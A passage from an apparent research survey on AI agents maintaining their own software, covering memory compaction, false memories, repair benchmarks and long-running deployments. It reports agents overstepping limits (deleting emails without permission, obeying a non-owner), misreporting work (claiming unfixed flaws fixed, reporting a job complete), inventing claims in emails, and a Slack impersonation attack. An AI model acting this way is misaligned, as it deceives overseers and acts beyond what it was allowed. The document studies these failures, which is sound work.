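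These are ordinary software bugs, and the failure rate fell as it normally does during debugging. The log can't show whether a note is false or incomplete, so the low failure rate is compatible with the large losses in AgingBench.

The monitoring is worth copying anyway. Each hook writes a short log entry, called a heartbeat, before it does its work, so a hook that stops running leaves a gap in the log. At the start of each session, a health gate runs eleven checks and reports either that all is well or what is wrong and how to fix it. For example, it checks whether the index is up to date, whether the expected heartbeats arrived and whether the server that prepares text for searching responds. It also distinguishes a server that is down from one that lacks its model, because the two faults need different repairs. Ordinary code runs all these checks, so the agent's model never assesses its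 own memory.

The gate doesn't detect a crash that comes before the heartbeat or a failure of the log itself. If a hook fails mid-session, nothing raises an alarm until the next session starts, which could be a long time for an agent that rarely restarts.

One fault the monitoring exposed was in the memory software's backup model for converting text into lists of numbers for searching. The backup produced 768 numbers per passage, but the index required 1,024, so it could never have worked, and each attempt to use it only added about 18 seconds of loading time. The gate now compares the two sizes when someone sets up the system.

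The agent did much of this upkeep itself. It sorted proposed memories, rebuilt outdated indexes and traced failures in its own hooks, while Helwig set the direction and approved the work. The software had automatically captured 340 decisions and dead ends from the transcripts, and only 106 survived review. Without sorting, most of this store would have been entries that the reviewers thought not worth keeping.

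The evidence comes from one project that never ran without the memory system for comparison, and the agent also extracted the paper's numbers and helped draft it. Helwig has published a plan for two 14-day tests, one with the memory's reminders switched off and one with the health gate off. Storing the right information may not be enough. In three consecutive sessions early in the project, the agent proposed building a component that already existed, although the component's design documents were in its input each time.

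### Standing instructions that disappear

Compaction tends to preserve an agent's task better than the rules for carrying it out. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule. Repeating the rule right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions only to 13. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task to deleting emails, which repeating the rule does not correct.

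In their wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such rules on average. A good current agent would probably keep more, because most of the summarising models were small and the researchers had placed a single rule in about 100,000 tokens of other material. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' requirements survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

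They also gave stronger models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary left out about one rule on average and the tenth nearly two, even though the models were instructed to keep constraints when summarizing. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Part of the rise may come from the mix of models, since Opus summarized its conversation less often than the two GPT models, which therefore produced a larger share of the later summaries. Task scores barely fell for the models with the largest input limits. The agent could reread its program from disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

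This is a problem for self-maintenance because "test the backup every month" is an instruction about how to work. If each compaction had an independent 36% chance of dropping the instruction, it would have about a 1% chance of surviving ten compactions. Real losses are probably less independent, since a prominent rule may survive every time. But an agent that forgets its upkeep routine loses repair coverage even though no component has failed.

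*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that, across seven models, forbidden actions rose from 0% with the rule in view to 30% after the context was compacted into a summary once. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in one of 15 runs when it worked from its own summary, and in eight of 15 when it worked from one by DeepSeek. Using a cheap model for summaries can therefore make an expensive model more likely to break rules.

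The harness can prevent this loss by keeping the rules outside the summary and reinserting them word for word after each compaction. This brought violations back to 0% in Chen's main test and used about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the rules and kept over 90% of them. Instructions that the harness reloads from a file at every step also survive compaction, so an owner should put lasting rules in that file rather than only mention them in a chat.

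### False memories

An agent can also remember things that never happened. *HaluMem* (2025) traced such errors to the steps in which memory systems extract and update entries, and found that they carry over into later answers. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) explains that the usual filters miss these errors because a false note can be just as recent and relevant as a true one. For example, a model might record that Alice graduated in 2015 when the source gives 2012. Every later search can return that note, and the agent may base new notes on it.

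When agents update their memory, they leave information out much more often than they invent it. The memory system in *TRUSTMEM* (2026), which learns from checks on each update, left something out in 8% of updates, distorted something in 0.14% and invented something in 0.01%. At those rates, about 80 of every 1,000 updates would omit something and one or two would record something false. Systems without such checks did worse. Heavy use may also make inventions more common, since *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) found them to be rare in normal use but more frequent when a model made hundreds of updates in a row.

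An agent can answer incorrectly even when its notes are correct. *TASK Memory* (2026) found that models sometimes followed outdated knowledge from their training even when they had been given the right note. An agent might record that a service has moved to a new address and still write code that uses the old one.

### Can an agent notice what it has lost?

A shortened summary still reads coherently, so an agent reading it sees no gap where a fact was lost. It may notice the loss when a question names the missing item. In the cosmetics example, the agent with the summary usually replied that the brand was not specified, while the one with the notebook confidently gave a wrong name. Accuracy fell when Zhu and colleagues turned their direct questions into tasks, such as drafting an email to the user's nutritionist. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and the agent asked the user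 for the missing detail in only a minority of them.

A model's internal activity may reveal memory problems that its answers don't. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which an agent applies old experience to a situation where it no longer holds. Monitoring the answers often failed to detect this, but a detector that read the model's internal activity could distinguish a misapplied memory from a sound one in 76% to 97% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. An agent could run such a detector if it hosts an open-weights model on its own server, but not if it rents a closed model, which doesn't expose that activity.

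A simpler method works with any model. A script stores some questions and answers where the agent can't edit them, asks the agent the questions after every rewrite, and compares its replies with the stored answers. With 20 questions, the script has an 88% chance of detecting a rewrite that lost a random tenth of the facts, but only a 2% chance if the rewrite lost one fact in a thousand. The questions should therefore cover the facts the agent can't do without, such as where its backups are. A script that only counted notes would have immediately caught the deletion of 86 of them.

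### What logs and backups can restore

An append-only log, to which the agent can add entries but not change old ones, is the best protection against bad rewrites because it preserves the original text. In AgingBench's third condition, the model almost always answered correctly when given the right original passages. But an agent using a log has to realise that something is missing and then find it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find the file. Scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. Naive RAG also keeps the whole conversation, but its accuracy still fell by 37 points.

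Backups work better for sudden damage, such as the mass deletion of notes, than for slow damage, where nobody knows which version is the last good one. If a harness keeps 30 daily backups and a false note first causes trouble 60 days after it was written, every backup contains the note. Restoring an old version also discards everything the agent has learned since, unless it can re-add the newer entries from a log.

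A log keeps false notes along with true ones. If it also holds the message or web page a note came from, the agent can compare the two and add a correction. It is better to compare them before storing the note, as ConsistencyGate does for facts and Slipstream does for summaries. Neither method catches a note that was true when the agent wrote it but has since gone out of date. The agent can only discover that by checking the current state of the world.

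An agent cannot use its memory to recover an event it never recorded, such as a payment made just before a crash. It has to check with the bank to find out whether the money went out.

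## Tests of AI systems on software maintenance

Once an agent has found the right notes, it still has to repair the software. Nearly all controlled tests of AI repair use software other than the agent's own. How far their results apply to self-maintenance depends on whether self-maintenance is a separate skill or ordinary coding work spread over a long time.

The argument for testing agents on ordinary coding work is that diagnosing, patching and testing code is the same work no matter who owns the code. If a library renames a function, the same error appears in an agent's harness as in an online shop's code, and the same edit fixes both. On this view, repair coverage will rise with coding ability, so self-maintenance does not need to be tested separately.

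The opposing argument is that self-maintenance adds several demands. An unattended agent has to notice the fault itself, whereas in a coding task somebody describes the work to it. It may have to work while impaired, for example with its memory search down or while running on a weak fallback model. It changes the system it is running on, so a bad edit can stop the repair halfway. It also has to avoid causing harm over many small repairs. An agent that breaks something in one repair out of fifty looks almost perfect in a single test, but over a year of weekly repairs it has a 65% chance of breaking something at least once.

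Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *SREGym* that keeping a live service running requires an operator to combine logs, performance figures and records of individual requests, and that the operator can tell whether a repair worked only by watching the running system. Tests of this work are therefore closer to self-maintenance than coding tests are, although the agent still works from a healthy machine and repairs someone else's service.

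### Repairing a project after a library update

BUMP is a collection of 571 library updates that each break a Java project's build. *Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the build errors and an analysis of what had changed in the library, and the models repaired some of the projects automatically. Compiler errors make these repairs easier because they show which line failed.

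In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) built a harder test called DepBench. They searched GitHub for updates that a bot had proposed and a person had finished by changing the project's code. Of 4,660 candidates, they kept 203 in which the update demonstrably broke the project and the developer's edit fixed it. Each agent gets the old project, an instruction to update the library, and an hour. The result must pass tests the agent has not seen.

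GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, the best of ten combinations of model and harness, passed 49% of the 203 tasks. All ten combinations failed the same 65 tasks. Newer models would probably do better. Luo and colleagues selected updates that somebody had already completed, so the human success rate on these tasks is necessarily 100%.

The agents most often failed by leaving a migration unfinished. In one project, a new version of a GitLab library switched its ID numbers to a larger integer type. Two agents updated the part of the program that contacts GitLab but left in place a helper function that converted the IDs back to the old type.

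*VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 307 updates that fix known security flaws. To pass, an agent has to install the update, remove the flaws, and keep the project building and passing its old tests. All three agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Who or what makes the update | All updates | Minor updates | Major updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script that only changes the version number | 47% | – | – |
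| Claude Code alone | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Code with a security scan | 78% | 88% | 61% |
| Snyk's repair agent | 90% | 96% | 81% |

Most of the researchers work for Snyk, which sells the winning agent and the scanner that decides whether a flaw is gone. This conflict of interest is less likely to bias the comparison between the first two rows. Claude Code alone failed 20 of the 144 updates that the script solved, usually because it chose a version that still had a flaw. A harness should therefore try the scripted update first and call the model only if that fails.

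Claude Code alone also left the flaw in place in 107 of its 124 failures, and in 70 of those it claimed to have fixed the flaw. An unattended agent has no owner to check such claims, so it needs a separate program to check them.

Models can also write code for the wrong version of a library. Pasiunaite and colleagues cite GitChameleon 2.0, a set of 328 Python problems that each require a particular library version. The largest commercial models solved only about half of them. In another test, stating the version in the prompt did not improve accuracy. Most of the agents in DepBench read the installed library's source code, which avoids some of these errors.

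### Maintaining a codebase through many changes

A repair can pass its tests and still make the next repair harder. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures this using 100 stretches of real Python projects' histories, averaging 233 days each. In each of up to 20 rounds, one copy of the model works out what the code still lacks and writes a short list of requirements, and another copy implements them. The changes stay in the code for the next round.

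Most of the 20 models broke at least one working feature in more than three quarters of the projects. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the projects. If the rounds are independent, a model needs about a 97% chance of avoiding such a regression in each round to have a 50% chance of avoiding one for 20 rounds. At one round a week, that model would still cause nearly two regressions a year. Most upkeep is simpler than a round of feature development, so the real rate should be lower.

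However, the models improved quickly. Each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and models from 2026 gained the most. These results date from March, so today's models would probably do better. Human developers still wrote code with a simpler structure than any of the 20 models did, by a standard measure of maintainability.

Each task in *SWE-EVO* (2025) requires a whole release's worth of changes at once, and an average of 793 existing tests per task check that nothing else breaks. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5 solved 21% of these tasks, compared with 65% of the isolated problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than the 21% itself. In *SWE-Chain* (2026), agents carried their own code forward through 155 upgrades across 12 separate chains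 of package releases, and still struggled to preserve existing functions.

### Diagnosing and repairing live faults

Some tests of operations cover only diagnosis. In OpenRCA, a model receives many gigabytes of recorded logs and measurements from a failure and must identify the cause. The best earlier scores listed in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) were between 34% and 47%, depending on which system had failed. *DataTrace* (November 2026) reported that strong models still solved well under half of the cases. It also reported that many correct answers in a successor test, OpenRCA 2.0, lacked sound evidence.

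Agents solved 11% of the operations scenarios in *ITBench* (2025). A newer version, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, uses recorded incidents from Kubernetes clusters. An agent scores zero if it misses any true cause, and loses marks for naming false ones. GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56%, but the two versions use different scoring, so the rise from 11% doesn't measure progress.

Clark and colleagues tested both diagnosis and repair by injecting 90 faults into live services. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and repaired 61% of them, or 54% when unrelated minor faults occurred in the background. The older problems, from ITBench and a similar test called AIOpsLab, were easier, and Stratus, an agent built for operations, repaired 83% of them. Some of the original ITBench problems were also badly designed, because in 8 of 18 repair problems a loop that restarted everything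 would clear the alert without fixing the fault.

The agents did much worse on unfamiliar faults. On 13 problems of kinds that earlier tests lacked, Codex and Stratus correctly diagnosed and repaired the fault less than 20% of the time. When a disk returned occasional read errors, the agents blamed the application, and none checked the disk. Stratus still had the best overall repair rate, 78.5%, which Clark and colleagues attribute to its ability to undo a failed repair and try again.

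*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 20 faults in realistic business software, including an online shop and a workplace chat system. Each agent has an hour. After it stops, a program keeps sending traffic for three minutes, restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent has damaged nothing else. The best configuration passed 64% of the time.

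The agents often found the right repair quickly, taking a median of 3.3 minutes to reach the first correct action. In 55% of the runs, they made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. About half of the rest failed because the agent stopped before the service had recovered. A backlog or duplicate records from the original fault might still have been causing errors. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, most often because the agent kept changing settings it should have left alone.

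Many repairs were also temporary. In 782 of the 1,948 failed runs, a change was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the fault's next trigger. A person would notice when the fault came back. An unattended agent that restarts every night could repair the same fault every day without recognising the fault, unless it kept a record of past repairs.

Most of these tests don't include people, so it is hard to compare AI systems with humans. An exception is DBA-Bench, a test of database repair that Fu and colleagues cite. Human database administrators safely repaired the database in 93% of its scenarios, compared with 18% for the best automated system.

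### Faults that nobody announces

In the tests so far, an instruction tells the agent that something is wrong. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) removes that instruction. Its program injects about 60 faults into a live service over an hour. Every two minutes, the agent starts up with a list of alerts and its own notes, and has to decide whether anything needs repair. It earns a third of the credit for linking alerts to a fault, a third for locating the cause, and a third for fixing it.

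The best agent scored 41 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the program removed them. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second with 33.5, ahead of Codex and Claude Code, whose best scores were 20 and 14. The best agent also relied heavily on rules, which sorted the alerts before the agent made its one model call in each cycle.

This schedule is far harsher than an agent's normal upkeep, with about six faults active at any time and each lasting only 4 to 12 minutes. The researchers also used cheaper models. One simple agent handled none of the faults from detection to repair in the full test, but 17% in shorter runs with only five faults. Speed alone does not explain the low scores, because several agents linked most of the alerts to faults but located few of the causes.

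*DevOps-Gym* reports similar results. On its about 700 tasks from Java and Go projects, agents struggled to fix bugs and could not handle monitoring at all.

### The Self-Defining Operator

Most repair agents start from scratch each time, even on faults they have fixed before. In *The Long Game*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington tested whether memory helps. Their Self-Defining Operator is a group of agents that installs applications and keeps them running.

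Before changing anything, the agents read the application's code and write a summary of how its parts fit together. One agent then proposes a repair, and another checks the result with health probes and tests. If the repair fails, a new agent starts with a summary of what the previous one tried. Once the application is healthy, the checking agent records the symptoms, cause and fix, and a monitor watches for the next fault.

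On SREGym, giving the operator records from an earlier run cut the mean time to repair by 38%. The earlier run used the same benchmark, so the experiment tests memory of recurring faults, not learning that carries over to new ones. Remembering past faults is still useful for upkeep because tokens expire repeatedly and a leaking process fills its memory again after each restart. Faster repair increases an agent's availability but not its mean lifetime, which depends on the share of faults it can repair.

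Li and colleagues also describe how an agent's memory can do harm. An old record might show that a service crashes without a certain setting. If a later version of the service no longer needs the setting, an agent that trusts the record could waste time on the wrong cause or put the setting back. The operator has also sometimes raised a memory limit instead of fixing the memory leak. This repair passes a health check but leaves a hidden fault, the kind that shortens an agent's lifetime most.

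### When the agent's own harness will not start

Suppose an agent, during its monthly library update, installs a new version of the library that its harness uses for web requests, then restarts. The new version has renamed a function that the harness needs, so the harness exits with an error before it sends anything to the model. The model would almost certainly get the one-line repair right, but only the harness can call the model, and the harness can't start.

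A second process, the supervisor, therefore has to act. If it only restarts the harness, the same error will occur every time, so it needs a known-good version to start instead. That version has to include the old libraries, because the harness's own code never changed. If the new version converts the agent's memory files when it starts, the supervisor also needs a copy of the files as they were before conversion.

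Finally, it needs a rule for rolling back, such as restoring the old version if the new one hasn't completed a test job within ten minutes. The job should include a call to the model, since a harness can start normally and still be unable to reach it. Luo and colleagues could test Codex only with GPT-5.5 because releases after 0.94.0 had dropped an interface that the other companies' models needed. An agent using one of those models through Codex would have been unable to call it after the update, even though the process was running.

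By 3:11 the old version is running again. The model can now read the saved error, correct the name in a separate copy of the harness, run the test job there and switch to the new version.

Let $b$ be the chance that an update stops the harness from starting, and $r$ the chance that the rollback works. If nothing else can restart the agent, the average number of updates before it stops for good is

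$$\frac{1}{b(1-r)}$$

With $b$ at 5% and no rollback, the agent lasts 20 updates, or less than two years. If the rollback works 95% of the time, the agent lasts 400 updates, or 33 years. The model's skill at repair doesn't appear in the formula because the model isn't running when the repair is needed.

A better model can reduce $b$ by testing each update on a copy first, but some faults will still get through. Luo and colleagues mention an automated library update at Spotify in September 2026 that passed the existing safety checks and then failed in use.

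A second agent could replace the supervisor and repair the harness directly. It would need its own harness and libraries, and it should update on a different day, or the same faulty release could stop both. Its unchanged installation would then serve as the known-good version.

### Coding scores and repair coverage

A correlation between models' coding and operations scores doesn't show that the two are one skill. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so their scores on any two tests will usually correlate. A correlation also doesn't show how high the scores are. A model could lead on both tests with 95% on coding and 20% on operations, and how long an agent keeps running depends on the operations score.

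Scores also depend on the harness, which makes comparison harder. In DepBench, GPT-5.5 passed 34% of the tasks in one harness and 49% in another. Even two tests of operations can rank models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Artificial Analysis's diagnosis test but came fifth of ten in Incident-Arena. The top model in Incident-Arena, GPT-6 Astra, is not among the top three in the diagnosis test.

Incident-Arena provides better evidence because it records where each run went wrong. Overall, 35% of the runs passed. Agents made the full repair in about 58% of runs, and about 59% of those runs passed. Finishing the job properly therefore mattered about as much as finding the repair, because perfecting either step alone would have raised the overall pass rate to nearly 60%. This is a rough comparison, since the full repair was probably easier to find on easier tasks.

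For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the highest setting raised the pass rate by only about five percentage points over the lowest, which is within the margin of error. Newer models did better. Averaged over all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs, compared with 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, compared with 36% for Opus 5. General progress seems to improve maintenance, as the first argument predicts. But a coding score can't replace a measure of repair coverage, because much of the work begins after the right edit has been made.

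The table shows how long an agent would last if its repair coverage equalled the best score on each test and something broke every 30 days.

| Test | Best automated result | Mean lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| VulnBump, security updates | 90% | 310 days |
| SREGym, live faults | 78.5% | 140 days |
| Incident-Arena, lasting repairs | 64% | 84 days |
| DepBench, difficult library updates | 49% | 59 days |
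| DBA-Bench, database faults | 18% | 37 days |

All of these estimates are well below the 590 days calculated earlier from time horizons. They are probably too low for everyday upkeep, because researchers tend to choose difficult faults and several of the tests used older models. VulnBump is the best guide to ordinary work, since its mix of updates resembles what Snyk finds in its customers' projects. An agent that matched the human success rate in DBA-Bench would last about 450 days.

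### The missing experiment

None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can detect and repair faults in its own stack without being prompted. SRE-Marathon comes closest, but the faults are in another system, and the agent's own harness, model and memory always work.

A direct test would give an agent an ordinary job, such as answering messages and publishing a weekly report, and never mention maintenance. A hidden program would then break parts of the agent's installation. It could kill a process, install an incompatible library, rename a field in an outside service's replies, expire a token that the agent can renew, or insert a false note into the agent's memory.

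The test needs comparison groups to show whether self-maintenance is a separate skill from ordinary repair. Some agents would face faults in their own stack, and others would face identical faults in another agent's stack. Half of each group would receive a description of the fault, and half would have to notice it themselves. If all four groups repaired about the same share of faults, self-maintenance would be ordinary repair work. If the agents without a description repaired a smaller share, that would suggest that their weakness is noticing faults. If agents did worse on their own stack even with a description, the difficulty would be working while impaired or changing the system they run on.

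Researchers should test each arrangement with and without a supervisor, so that the model doesn't get credit for simple restarts. They should also run some agents without introducing any faults, to measure how often an agent damages a healthy system with unnecessary repairs. They should count a repair only if it survives a restart, and record any new faults it causes.

The experiment would need about 140 faults in each group to distinguish 95% repair coverage from 85%. At one fault per agent per month, each group would need 47 agents running for three months, far longer than the one-hour limit in several of these benchmarks or the time limits in replication tests. Simulated dates could shorten the wait for tokens to expire, but slow damage to the agent's memory would still appear only after many real sessions.

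## Human upkeep behind agents that ran for months

Until somebody runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from agents that people have put to work in public for weeks or months. Their operators tend to describe what the agents decided, built or sold, and mention repairs only in passing. A short checklist helps to find the missing work:

- Accounts: who created them, and who logs in again when a session ends?
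- Money: who pays for the model, the server and whatever the agent buys?
- Restarts: who or what starts a stopped process again?
- Harness: who fixes and updates the software around the model?
- Model: who chooses a replacement when the provider withdraws the old one?
- Correction: who notices that the agent is doing its job badly, and tells it?

Correction is on the list because of silent degradation, in which every process runs but the work is wrong.

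### AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment in which more than 15 agents, each with its own Linux computer, share a group chat and pursue goals such as organising a park clean-up or selling merchandise. It has run every weekday since April 1, 2025. The agents keep their memory when the goal changes, so they have some of the longest continuous histories of any agents. Binksmith reports in *How the AI Village works* that the staff usually set a new goal each Monday and send perhaps one to four steering messages a week. With 15 agents each running 20 hours a week, that is one message for every 75 to 300 hours of agent work.

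Messages are only a small part of the upkeep. The staff give each new agent a Google Workspace account and a GitHub account, and the agents publish websites with a token that belongs to the Village's GitHub organisation. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, can't read screenshots, so the staff set up a script that lets it use Gmail from the command line. They also wrote extra instructions for the Gemini agents, which kept making the same mistakes, and they pause the whole Village when the harness needs fixing. A charity pays the computing bill of about $10,000 a month. Each agent keeps its original model and ends when the provider shuts that model down. New models join as new agents.

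The schedule also gives the staff plenty of time for repairs that no viewer would see. When the agents ran four hours each weekday, they were off for 148 of the 168 hours in a week. If a login expired overnight, somebody could renew it before the agents started at 10 a.m. A later version of AI Village's FAQ lists an eight-hour day, which still leaves 128 hours a week. The staff hope to run the agents around the clock eventually, which would be a much harder test of upkeep.

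The agents needed less help as models improved. According to AI Village's review of 2025, which covers 19 models and 16 goals, viewers could at first write in the group chat, where they got agents unstuck and occasionally trolled them. The staff closed the chat to viewers during the summer. After that, the staff stepped in mainly to set goals, or when agents seemed to give up or ran into technical problems they couldn't solve.

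In the most striking case, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it kept misclicking. It recorded the failures in its memory as software bugs, which led it to expect more bugs, and it published a plea for help as a "trapped" AI. Other agents read its complaints and began to doubt their own computers, which were working. An unattended agent that mistakes its own errors for bugs might try to repair software that isn't broken. Gemini 3 Pro, which joined later that year, kept working through setbacks.

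AI Village presents these events as examples of what can happen, not as measurements. Each model had only one instance with one memory, and the staff were improving the harness at the same time, so better models may not explain the whole drop in human help.

Human involvement also grew in one respect. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or the success of a game. The staff told the agents to stop writing to strangers unprompted. They must now request approval before they contact anyone who hasn't written to them first.

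### Andon Labs' vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests AI agents by having them run small businesses. According to IntuitionLabs, it launched Project Vend with Anthropic in mid-2025, in which Claude ran a small office vending shop. By that August, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, and they had sold more than $14,000 of goods in total. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) concludes that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention".

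The staff did physical work such as restocking the machines. They also issued refunds by hand, reviewed outgoing emails and completed the last step of each purchase. When an agent started giving things away, employees or friendly customers reminded it that it was supposed to make money. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of shop credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. It offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 in the same promotion. The agent wrote to Andon for guidance and canceled the orders only after somebody asked whether the promotion was affordable.

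The company's report also describes a time when Andon's staff were slow to respond while customers of one shop waited for refunds. After half an hour, the shop's managing agent was describing a "nuclear" payment crisis in capital letters and filling its task list with meaningless entries. An agent without an owner would have to go months without a reply, and those entries would still be in its memory when it next needed to find something.

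People also repaired the harness. The link to Slack, the office chat system, originally gave the agents only each user's display name, so someone was able to copy an employee's profile and persuade an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The person who had to approve the purchase stopped it.

### The shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm

In 2026 Andon moved on to larger businesses. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Andon formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

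Luna described the arrangement in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, 13 days after the market opened. It had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed the work schedule without anyone's approval. But when a checkout tool broke, it immediately reported the fault to "the Board", because "I can't work around broken infrastructure". The Board seems to consist of people at Andon, since Luna told Sherwood News that advisers there "help with certain things". Luna also couldn't create an account on the forum Hacker News, even with permission. It's unclear from the post whether Luna lacked the skill to repair the checkout tool or only access to the code.

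The shop's best-known incident was a memory failure. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. Andon then asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at Andon reviewed and carried out. A health probe would have missed the problem because no process had crashed and no tool had returned an error.

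Someone has also changed Luna's model. Stan lists it as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August 2026, but a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) includes a shop screen showing the name Claude Fable 5.2. Luna kept its name and job through the change, unlike the agents in AI Village.

The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. It did much of the setup itself, including arranging electricity, internet, job advertisements and accounts with wholesalers (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Mona also obtained a permit for outdoor seating from the police, through a website that didn't require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedish banks issue to their customers (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). A site that did require it would probably have stopped the agent.

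Daily ordering went worse. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, as well as 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Andon says this happened because the agent forgets old orders once they drop out of the text the model can see. The baristas pointed out the mistakes, and suppliers received repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" asking them to cancel or change orders. The police sent back the first permit application because Mona had sketched a street it had never seen. Willison objects that none of these outsiders had agreed to take part, and argues that Andon's own staff should check messages and orders that affect other people.

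### Andon's later claims

By June 2026, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson was much more positive. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that the machine at Anthropic did so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". After a year, he doubted that people could do much better. This is plausible because a vending machine is a narrow, repetitive business, models improved greatly during that year, and AI Village saw a similar trend with different tasks.

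Performance still depended on the setting. In December 2025, about when the Anthropic machine was becoming boring, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded another machine to give away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Petersson also conceded that the shop and the café were messier than vending. Before a conference in June, dozens of simultaneous requests from Fortune's staff overwhelmed one of Andon's agents. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the event.

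Petersson's description of the businesses as having no human decision-makers could be accurate and still leave out most upkeep, because restocking a shelf, repairing a checkout tool and installing a new model aren't business decisions. In September 2026 Andon began offering its software to other companies through a waiting list. If customers hand their businesses to these agents, one team at Andon can maintain the harness for all of them, but a bad update could stop all the businesses.

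### OpenClaw agents at the Bau Lab

The Bau Lab at Northeastern University ran six OpenClaw agents in February 2026. The agents ran for weeks rather than months, but the lab published unusually detailed records. Each agent ran day and night on its own rented virtual machine and could install software and edit its own instructions.

Bau Lab's *Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw* gives good examples of self-maintenance. After a restart removed some libraries that the agents' browsers needed, the agents worked out which were missing, installed them and wrote a start-up script to prevent the same fault after the next restart. When the program that connected them to their email crashed at 3 a.m., they logged in again and updated their settings without being asked. The start-up script is the kind of lasting repair that agents often failed to make in the Incident-Arena benchmark.

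The same page describes how the agents first set up their email and adds, "Nobody told them how." In *Agents of Chaos*, the lab's research report, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues write that this step "required significant human assistance". Both accounts may be partly true if the agents worked out the installation while people handled the sign-up. The page also lists "a website about itself" among the things the agents built, so its account may be partly the agents' own.

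Shapira and colleagues describe much more human work. Scheduled jobs often failed until an upgrade of OpenClaw on February 10. Before then, people had to notice the failures, restart jobs or tell an agent to check its email. Getting that instruction right took several days because one agent kept answering messages it had already answered. OpenClaw wakes its agents every 30 minutes so that they can work without being asked, but these agents rarely did and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions.

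The agents also created new upkeep. One agent, Ash, deleted its own email set-up when someone other than its owner asked it to, and the owner reinstalled it by hand. Another time, a user asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file and watch whether it became out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the job was complete. Such scripts use memory and processing time until somebody finds and stops them.

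Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break these agents, so an ordinary owner should see fewer faults. But three weeks is too short for most tokens to expire or for a provider to retire a model.

### The checklist applied

| Upkeep | AI Village | Andon's vending machines, 2025 | Andon's shop and café | Bau Lab's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Staff, with some sign-ups by agents | Not reported | Mona opened several; Luna could not open some | Agents, with much human help |
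| Money | A charity | Starting funds not reported; staff completed purchases | Andon | Not reported |
| Restarts | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | People, and sometimes agents |
| Harness | Staff | Andon | Luna reported a fault to its Board | People, while agents added tools |
| Model | Nobody; the agent ends | Not reported | Changed in the shop, presumably by Andon | No change reported |
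| Correction | Staff, early viewers and other agents | Staff and customers | Andon, baristas, suppliers and police | Owners |

The restart row has the most gaps, although every one of these systems must have stopped at some point. A supervisor may have restarted them, or an engineer may have done so without thinking it worth recording. The correction row is the most complete, and forgetting is a recurring reason for correction. Besides Luna's policy and Mona's orders, Binksmith mentions an agent that forgot it had a Twitter account and never posted again, even though its login could still have been valid.

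People also stayed available in two smaller deployments, Anderson's Hive and Helwig's simulation project.

### Which help the agents needed

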